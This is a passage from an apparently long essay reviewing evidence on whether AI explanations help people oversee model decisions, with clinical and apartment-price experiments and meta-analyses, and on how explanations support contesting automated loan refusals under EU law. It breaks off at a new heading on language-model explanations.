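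Something similar may have happened in an experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). When the AI's advice was correct, written explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

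Some studies can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a positive result, but it included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so anything that made participants agree with the advice more often would have improved their accuracy.

People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations increased participants' trust and their sense of understanding, which partly explained why they relied on the AI too much. Participants whose test results showed that they understood the role of the inputs made better decisions. Babic and colleagues call a false sense of understanding "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

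*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that good explanations may partly make up for the trust a medical system loses by being unreliable. This is a danger for hospitals, because doctors are right to stop trusting an unreliable system.

### Readable models and apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people used a linear model to estimate apartment prices in New York. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

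In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. Their reported confidence in the model was a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than that of people with the eight-input black box. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. They should have on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants' final estimates.

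The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 new participants. These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what most supporters of transparency would expect.

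One possible reason is that the weights distracted people from the strange layout of the apartment. Another is that participants had first guessed what the model would predict, and people who could see the weights guessed a high price and then stayed close to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people instead gave their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

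weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the readable two-input model and the eight-input black box. This time, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected its predictions for unusual apartments as well as people who couldn't.

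In the last experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than participants who saw no warning. Seeing the weights was still a disadvantage for people who weren't warned, but that disadvantage essentially disappeared for those who were.

The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model on one task, so trained staff might do better. The experiments also give some support to readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors could read the model's weights, so they knew that an apartment with too many bathrooms would make the model predict badly. A bank's validator could find weaknesses in the same way, even if the loan officers who use the model every day would not.

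### Whether a person and a model beat the better of the two

Many experiments find that people decide better with an AI system that explains itself than they do alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies, and in all of them the AI would have done better still without the person. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87.0%. In another, on loan defaults, the AI's help closed only about 68% of the gap between unaided people's performance and the AI's.

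If the AI is much better than the person, an explanation can raise the person's accuracy just by persuading them to agree more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. Participants who had the AI's help all saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words chosen with LIME.

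| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with an explanation of the recommendation | 88% |

People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks. But explanations never improved accuracy significantly over the confidence score alone, which is much easier to produce.

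For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages don't show these opposite effects. DARPA's managers had reported that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. The book review results fit that report better, since people given explanations were about 5% more accurate on the AI's mistakes. Most people could recognise those mistakes unaided, so the participants may have learned to be sceptical.

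The explanations of the logic questions suggest why people accept wrong answers. No automated method gave reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each answer, including the wrong ones. If every recommendation comes with a plausible argument, the argument doesn't help the reader decide whether to accept the recommendation.

Bansal and colleagues also tried adding an explanation supporting the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, but those who doubted a recommendation still had to find the right answer, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

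### Clinicians and biased models

Clinicians know far more about their task than crowdworkers do, so they might be better at noticing a bad explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

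Each clinician first judged two cases without AI. They then judged six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
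|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost to the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have undone more than half of that loss or made it slightly worse. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have done better without the biased model.

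The result is more worrying because the researchers had tried to make the bias obvious. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to the diagnosis. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. The clinicians answered a web survey and were younger than average, so they may have been less careful than they would be with real patients.

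### The clinical critique and the replies

Two years before Jabbour's team published these results, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had warned against requiring AI used in clinics to be explainable, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They accepted that explanations could help people study a model's general behaviour, but objected to using them for decisions about individual patients, because a doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible and has to rely on intuition. They argued that thorough validation achieves the aims of explanation more directly.

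Heat maps don't show what in the highlighted area the model responded to, a weakness Malizia and Paternò described for pneumonia. Some saliency methods produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* also reports that saliency tools were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays.

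Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this criticism mostly applies to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. A patient's glucose level is meaningful on its own. If an explanation attributes a prediction to glucose and body mass index, a doctor may be able to judge whether that makes sense, compare it with other test results and report a pattern that looks wrong.

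This is a good reply to the claim that doctors can't check individual explanations, but it doesn't show that they will check them. Bathrooms and floor area also have clear meanings, and people who could see how the housing model used them were worse at correcting its errors. Cinà and colleagues recommend training users, and add that researchers often misuse statistical tests, but nobody concludes that science should abandon the tests. Training might well help, although the clinicians in Jabbour's study already had medical training, and the biased models misled them with or without heat maps.

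Cinà and colleagues also deny that one must choose between explanation and validation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. An explanation can show that a model is medically implausible before anyone pays for a trial. This argument is stronger because it relies on developers with time to investigate rather than a doctor in the middle of a shift. It is also consistent with the critics' main recommendation, since Cinà and colleagues agree that every model needs thorough evaluation.

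The philosopher Grote considers building interpretable models from the start more promising than either post hoc explanation or relying on validation alone. These models avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations, but someone still has to test whether clinicians make better decisions with them.

More recent evidence on medical images is inconclusive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted Grad-CAM maps, but the survey did not test whether the maps improved their decisions.

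### What the pooled results show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Including explanations with the AI's output made no significant difference.

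A much better predictor was who was more accurate to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone beat people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study show the contrast:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

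Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review is least reliable on the tasks where people need the AI most.

The same three researchers now run an automated analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results from 420 papers on generative AI, and the overall pattern is similar. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, people's improvement over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

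That change is encouraging, and explanations from generative AI may be easier to use than a list of numbers. However, the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. A larger gain over people working alone could also come from accepting more advice from a better AI. The researchers report no similar link between explanations and outperforming whichever does better alone, the person or the AI.

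### When explanations do help

People seem to benefit more from explanations when they can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) checked which experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis told participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When participants got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

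None of these experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference in results could have another cause. Bansal's participants received feedback after every answer, and explanations still didn't help them more than confidence scores did. It's still plausible that feedback helps people use explanations, because someone who sees outcomes can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

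Lenders would find it hard to provide this feedback, because loans can take years to repay and lenders can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Explanations should also help when they make an answer quick to check. If a model recommends refusing an applicant because of a default in March, a loan officer can open the file and see whether there was one, which could reveal a wrong record within a minute. A statement that income contributed −10 points gives the officer nothing to look up, and checking it would mean repeating the model's calculation.

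*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some indirect support for this distinction. Participants who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. The study can't show that the evidence made people more careful, since sceptical people may be more likely to look at it.

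Some studies find that explanations help people reject bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from 2026, describes an experiment in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople read radiology reports. In some cases, the reader's own judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but the explanation of that prediction led the reader to the right answer. The explanation apparently made the reader think again, which is what a supervisor would want.

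### Rules that count on human oversight

Several rules on AI assume that a person will notice when a model is wrong, including the AI Act's article on human oversight and the insurance supervisors' advice to add oversight when a model is hard to explain. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

The experiments give little reason to think that an explanation alone makes human review effective. Clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that a model was relying on irrelevant parts of an X-ray, but it still misled them. If a regulator accepts human oversight in place of explainability, the overseer also has to find mistakes in a model that the firm itself can't explain.

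A test of human oversight has to count the correct recommendations that overseers overturn as well as the mistakes they catch. Suppose a lender's model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and its loan officers respond to advice as participants who were given explanations did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The officers would correct about 19 of the model's 50 mistakes and overturn about 241 of its correct recommendations. They would probably follow such an accurate model more often than those participants followed theirs, but the lender can't know how often without measuring it.

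A regulator could therefore ask firms to test the staff who oversee their models as well as the models themselves. The firm would mix cases with known model errors into a realistic set, and record how many errors the staff corrected and how many correct outputs they overturned. It could run the test with and without explanations, and keep the explanations only if they helped. It could also test having people record their own judgement first and warning them about unusual cases, both of which worked in the apartment experiments. Providers could describe such cases in the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act requires from them.

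If the AI is better than the staff at a task, the test may show that human review lowers average accuracy. A legislator might still want a person involved, because an applicant can give that person information the model never had, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else.

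## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge a decision

A refused applicant who can prove that a recorded debt belongs to someone else wants contestability, which is the possibility of showing the lender that the refusal was wrong and having it reversed. An applicant whose debt is real may only want to know how much to pay off before applying again. Paying off the debt and reapplying is an example of recourse, which means accepting that the refusal was right and changing one's own circumstances so that a later decision comes out differently.

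The difference affects what an explanation should contain. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse requires information about things a person can change, such as debt or work experience. A complaint is often about things a person can't change, such as race or age, so a single counterfactual explanation will rarely be enough for both. Recourse may also bring the lender a customer who can repay, while a successful complaint can make it lose money and trust, which gives it a reason to hide the error.

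According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse should make a person more likely to repay as well as more likely to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation doesn't guarantee this, and it doesn't show how to bring about the change it describes. Karimi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2021 to model how a person's circumstances affect one another and recommend the actions that would lead to approval with the least effort.

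### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own aims. A lender wants to approve the people who will repay, but it can't see the future, so it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves those above some threshold τ. This gives three decisions to compare:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve if the applicant would in fact repay.
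- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if P(repay | x) > τ, where x is the applicant's true data and P is the real share of such people who repay.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

Suppose the lender's threshold is 90%, and 800 of every 1,000 people with the refused applicant's income and debt would repay. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, because 80% is below the threshold, but normatively wrong for the 800 who would have repaid. An applicant who says "I would have repaid" may be right even though the lender followed its policy. The lender has broken its policy only if an error in the model's estimate or the data on file changed the decision.

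Most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender can't easily dismiss an argument that relies on the lender's own policy. But this standard doesn't help an applicant who thinks 90% is too strict, or that the lender's past data reflect discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but they don't examine those grounds.

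### When an explanation clashes with common sense

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can find errors by comparing explanations with their own intuitions. The refused applicant in the loan example earned €40,000, owed €20,000 and scored 20, when approval required 40. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood attributed a drop of about 10 points to the high income. Most people would expect a higher income to help, so the explanation seems to show that the model made a mistake and that the refusal should not stand.

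Freiesleben and colleagues agree that the model must have made a mistake if more income should never lower the score, but the mistake may not be in this decision. Someone with the same debt and an average income would score 30, so the model would be wrong about at least one of these two people. Raising the applicant's score to 30 or lowering the other person's to 20 would remove the conflict, and the lender would still refuse the applicant's loan in either case.

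They prove similar results for three kinds of intuition, in each case assuming that the intuition is correct:

| What people expect | Explanation that may conflict with it | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people get the same decision | Counterfactual | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere near this person |
| More of an input always helps, or always hurts | LIME | The model's probability is wrong somewhere near this person |
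| Certain facts are enough for approval | Anchor | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere near this person |

The LIME result also requires a good fit. If LIME gives an input the weight w, its average squared error near the person must be smaller than the variance of w times that input. Otherwise the true relationship could be rising while LIME's line falls. A rising curve comes closest to a falling line when it is flat, and its error is then exactly that variance. The result for anchors, which are rules that almost always lead to the same decision, requires enough overlap between the anchor and the facts people consider sufficient.

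Someone can find a real error in a model's decisions and still have no claim to a loan. Suppose a lender should approve only applicants whose true chance of repaying, x, is at least 50%, but a bad model approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns from a counterfactual that a person just above 0.25 would have got the loan. The two are nearly identical, so one of the decisions must be wrong. The approval is the wrong one, because both applicants are below 50%.

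Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the loan amount a positive weight. The applicant could easily use this as recourse by asking for 38 more, but that wouldn't make them any more likely to repay. It is ambiguous as grounds for a complaint, because the model may be wrong to approve the larger loan rather than to refuse the smaller one.

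They picked this applicant because, of all the refusals, this one had the closest counterfactual. They had let the decision tree grow without limit, and it was correct on only 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been correct on 70%. Anyone who saw this explanation would have good reason to distrust the whole model, even if the explanation proved nothing about a single refusal.

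Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract, and a very high income may come from irregular self-employment.

All this weakens Selbst and Barocas's idea less if the applicant wants a review than if they want the decision reversed. Huang and Grote argue that the two require different strengths of evidence. A clash with intuition could often justify a review, in which a person looks at the file again. Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical even of this, because nearly every model makes errors on some cases similar to nearly anyone's, but they accept that such a clash can be a starting point.

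### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Three other kinds of evidence bear directly on the applicant's own case. One is disagreement between equally good models. Different random choices in training would have produced a different model from the Rashomon set. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 35 of them approve the refused applicant. If approval is correct, 65% of the models are wrong about this person, and if refusal is correct, 35% are. In general,

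probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the lender must draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's data, because it could otherwise choose models that match its decision.

The guarantee can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right, because the smaller share can never exceed 50%. If 90 of the 100 models approved the applicant, the guaranteed chance of error would be only 10%, although the applicant would have a much stronger case than that figure suggests. The split is still worth knowing, because the lender would have to explain why it relied on one of the ten models that refused.

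Wrong data make a simpler case. Suppose the applicant owes €12,000, but the lender's file lists €20,000. With the correct figure, the model's score would be 52, enough for approval. If the true debt were €18,000, the score would be 28 and the refusal would stand, so the applicant has to show that the error changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data used about them and to have "what-if" access, which would let them enter a limited number of alternative values and see the result. The lender could reject that result as evidence only by saying that its own model was unreliable.

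A counterfactual explanation may not reveal an error in the data behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it was about that ratio. The bank could more easily ask applicants to check their records.

The last kind is evidence the model has no input for. The applicant might have a signed contract for the sale of a flat that will pay off the whole debt next month. A loan officer could take this into account, but a model with inputs only for income and debt can't. The refusal may therefore be wrong given everything the applicant can show, even if it is correct given those two inputs. The applicant then has to persuade the lender that the new fact matters enough to change the decision, because the lender usually has no model that includes it.

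To support this, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that basing ideal predictions on more information doesn't increase the average number of normatively wrong decisions. They state this result for any decision threshold, but it is guaranteed only for a threshold of 50%. For example, suppose a lender with a 90% threshold has 100 applicants who look alike, and 95 of them would repay. The lender approves them all and makes five mistakes. New information then separates them into a group of 60, who would all repay, and a group of 40, of whom 35 would. The lender now refuses the 40, because their 87.5% chance of repaying is too low, and makes 35 mistakes. More information still helps this lender, because a 90% threshold implies that one default is as bad as nine lost customers, but it doesn't always reduce the number of people who are unjustifiably refused.

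Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR. The right to express one's point of view supports letting people submit new evidence, and under recital 71, organisations should correct inaccurate data. What-if access fits quite well with the Court of Justice's suggestion that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. The argument for disclosing how other models would have decided is much weaker, because neither the GDPR nor the judgment mentions models that a company didn't use.

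Training extra models and reading applicants' evidence would cost lenders money, and letting applicants run what-if queries could reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision means little unless the company provides such evidence, and that a company unable to do so should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Finding the right counterfactual

A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. If a model rejected a job applicant but would have invited them to an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, the applicant has a reason to demand a new decision. Huang and Grote argue that this holds even if the smallest change that would have led to an interview was an innocent one, such as one more year of experience. A program that reports only the smallest change would then leave out the evidence of discrimination.

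Employers also can't rule out discrimination by checking one characteristic at a time. A model might reject a black woman, and also reject a white woman or a black man with the same record, but accept a white man. Two characteristics give three combinations of changes to check, and ten give more than a thousand. Whoever chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out any that suggest discrimination.

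Sometimes even the right counterfactual isn't enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers that used personality tests. The discrimination lawsuit over his rejections alleged that the tests had nothing to do with the work and excluded people with certain mental health conditions. A counterfactual could show that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness explained the score and didn't affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs supported him on this, but another applicant with the same score might have no such reports.

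In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that his risk would be low if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he has a good argument that he belongs to the other 5%.

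His diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues would call neglected evidence. The counterfactual helped him see which medical fact to bring up, though it didn't prove the prediction wrong. The best reply to their argument about errors "somewhere" seems to be that an explanation can help someone find decisive evidence without being decisive itself. This only works for people who know enough to recognize that evidence, though, and a patient who had never heard of the link between iron and fatigue would probably have missed it.

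Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, much like what-if access. The limit is needed because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer private data from it. They also want case workers who know the law, the subject and the model to help choose the questions, as a doctor asks a patient with a headache about things the patient wouldn't have thought to mention. But counterfactuals were attractive because they could be produced cheaply and automatically, and case workers would make explanations far more expensive.

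### Whether people have a right to an explanation

In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation on the basis of what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Huang and Grote describe it, this includes being able to navigate an institution's rules to reach one's goals and to contest its decisions. Vredenburgh also suggested using case workers, so her argument doesn't require everyone to understand a model on their own.

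Some critics reply that the right would hold algorithms to a higher standard than other decision procedures, since companies and public bodies have never had to be this transparent. Others, including Grote in earlier work with Paulo, doubt that laypeople can make real use of technical explanations. They would rather have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as regulators do for medicines.

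That would protect people from bad models but do little for someone with a wrong record or an unusual medical condition. Huang and Grote similarly reply that the critics' alternatives leave out the individual's ability to act. They don't settle how much money and secrecy an institution should have to give up to preserve that ability.

### How lawyers and legal researchers rate the methods

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a loan refusal. They contacted about 30 specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews. The loan model was a random forest that classified 81.5% of test cases correctly. The experts had to imagine they were advising the bank. Each expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: SHAP, counterfactuals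 from the program DiCE, and rules from the program LORE.

| Method | Experts | Would it let the customer contest the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Generally no |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority |
| LORE | 4 | As many said no as were undecided |

The global chart did badly because it had no information about the customer's own case. Experts liked that DiCE let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly, but most thought DiCE was no use for judging whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One said it "seems great to make a customer happy" but didn't help to assess discrimination. Another thought that with local SHAP, customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would at least know where to ask further.

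Each expert judged one customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one it had rated wrongly. Their opinions of the explanations hardly differed between the two. This fits the view that such explanations reveal little about whether a particular refusal was right, though nine people are too few to prove it. The study measured what lawyers thought of the explanations, not whether anyone could use them to win a complaint. The experts showed no concern about conflicts of interest in the questionnaires, which they answered as advisers to the bank, but some did see such conflicts in the interviews, where they could also give their personal opinions.

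Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to turn legal requirements into a score. They say that earlier studies, including a 2024 paper by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and others on what European law requires of explanations, had not systematically matched methods to legal duties. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and decided which properties each part of the AI Act calls for. For each category of properties, a method's score is

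sum of (λ × rating) / sum of λ

where λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. Dividing by 5 puts the result on a scale up to 1, and the overall score is the average of the categories. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, this gives:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
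| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

DiCE loses most of its points on robustness because it can give different counterfactuals each time it runs. SHAP wins mainly because of its perfect mark for faithfulness, but that mark is hard to accept. SHAP can assign a value of zero to an input that strongly affects the model's score, and its values can be no better than guessing at predicting what a change would do. If SHAP were rated 3 instead of 5 for faithfulness, it would score 0.67 and have no lead.

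The ratings are the least certain part of the method. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights λ by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings in the same way. They also say that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. None of the seven properties measures whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision, although the researchers regard this as one purpose of Article 86. That may explain why the lawyers in the other study disagreed about SHAP, the clear winner here.

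### Reasons that are not the model's reasons

In law, a reason given for a decision normally has to be one the decision-maker actually relied on. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that post hoc explanations fail this test. They describe the typical method as building a simple model to imitate a black box, then presenting the simple model's reasons as the black box's. They call such methods "insincere-by-design" because the explanation comes from a model that didn't make the decision.

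Babic and Cohen give three main consequences: the explanations don't reliably help people plan, don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and can't support blame. Judging whether a lender deserves blame for a refusal requires knowing what motivated it, and an imitation of the model built afterwards can't show that. Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, and would rather have lawmakers openly accept some loss of accuracy than believe that explanations spare them from choosing between accuracy and interpretability. For credit data, the loss may often be small.

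This objection is most convincing for LIME, which fits a second model. It is less convincing for a counterfactual. The statement that the refused applicant would have got the loan with a debt of €15,000 comes from running the lender's own model and is exactly true.

Another possible reply is that people also give their reasons after they decide. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during a case. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) from the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but the facts and the law must support the written judgment.

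### Justification in place of technical explanation

Górski concludes that a refused borrower needs a justification more than a technical explanation. The justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argue that they support the decision. Methods such as SHAP arose to meet developers' needs, and lawyers who saw their output in earlier studies found it unlike anything they normally used. Giving consumers such output would be a "regulatory fiction", because the lender would appear to comply with the law without telling consumers anything they could use.

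The legal basis would be Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Górski also compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in court. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they can't justify a judgment just by saying the expert decided. By the same reasoning, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal just by citing a score.

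The lender might justify the refusal by saying that it does not lend to people whose debts are at least half their annual income, because too many of them have defaulted. It would add that the applicant owes €20,000 and earns €40,000 a year. This justification is much easier to challenge than a list of Shapley values. The applicant could dispute the debt figure, show that the flat sale will pay off the debt, or argue that the rule is unreasonable.

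But the lender's model doesn't follow that rule. It would approve someone who owes the same €20,000 but earns only €20,000, so that their debts equal a full year's income. The justification is clear and sounds sensible, but the model didn't use that reason. A judge's written reasons bind the judge to some extent, because lawyers can compare them with other judgments and an appeal court can overturn them. A borrower usually has no other decisions to compare. US law also requires lenders to give the reasons they actually considered, and the Court of Justice requires them to explain the procedure "actually applied", so a good argument composed afterwards wouldn't be enough.

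A lender could meet both demands by writing its justification first and then using a model that follows it, such as a points score in which it is prepared to defend every rule. If it keeps the black box, someone has to test the justification against the model's decisions. The refused applicant could do this with one what-if query, by entering an income of €20,000 and seeing the lender approve the loan.

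## Explaining the output of language models

The refused applicant's what-if query works because the lender's model has two inputs and one score. A lender could instead give a large language model the whole application file, including bank statements, emails and a letter from an employer, and ask it whether to approve the loan. This is still mostly hypothetical, since none of the banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring. The applicant would have the same right to reasons, but the lender would find it much harder to give them.

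### Why feature attribution fits text poorly

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, a program draws one according to those probabilities, and the process starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole reply y to an input x is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Feature attribution divides one number among a short list of inputs, and for a language model it isn't obvious what that number should be. For a model that assesses loan applications, it could be the probability that the decision is "refuse". But many current models write pages of reasoning before they decide, and by then this probability depends heavily on that reasoning. An attribution might correctly give most of the weight to the model's own sentence "the applicant cannot afford the repayments",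 and the applicant still wouldn't know what in the file led to that sentence.

The inputs are just as hard to choose. A word like "not" means little alone, but deleting it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An analyst could treat each paragraph or document as one input, but that choice would affect the explanation, as the choice of image patches does in LIME.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing when the input is long. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) calculated SHAP values for small language models that received loan applications as 21 named fields. Even with a fast version of SHAP, explaining one application took about 440 runs of the model. By the same formula, a file of 2,000 words would take about 40,000 runs if each word counted as an input.

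A program draws a language model's tokens at random, so the same applicant's file can lead to approval on one run and refusal on the next. If the model refuses an applicant in six runs out of ten, a particular refusal is partly due to chance, and no fact in the file fully explains it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers therefore shouldn't judge a language model's explanations by a single run.

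Researchers have also looked for explanations in the reasons a model gives when asked for them, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and its internal calculations.

### Asking the model for its reasons

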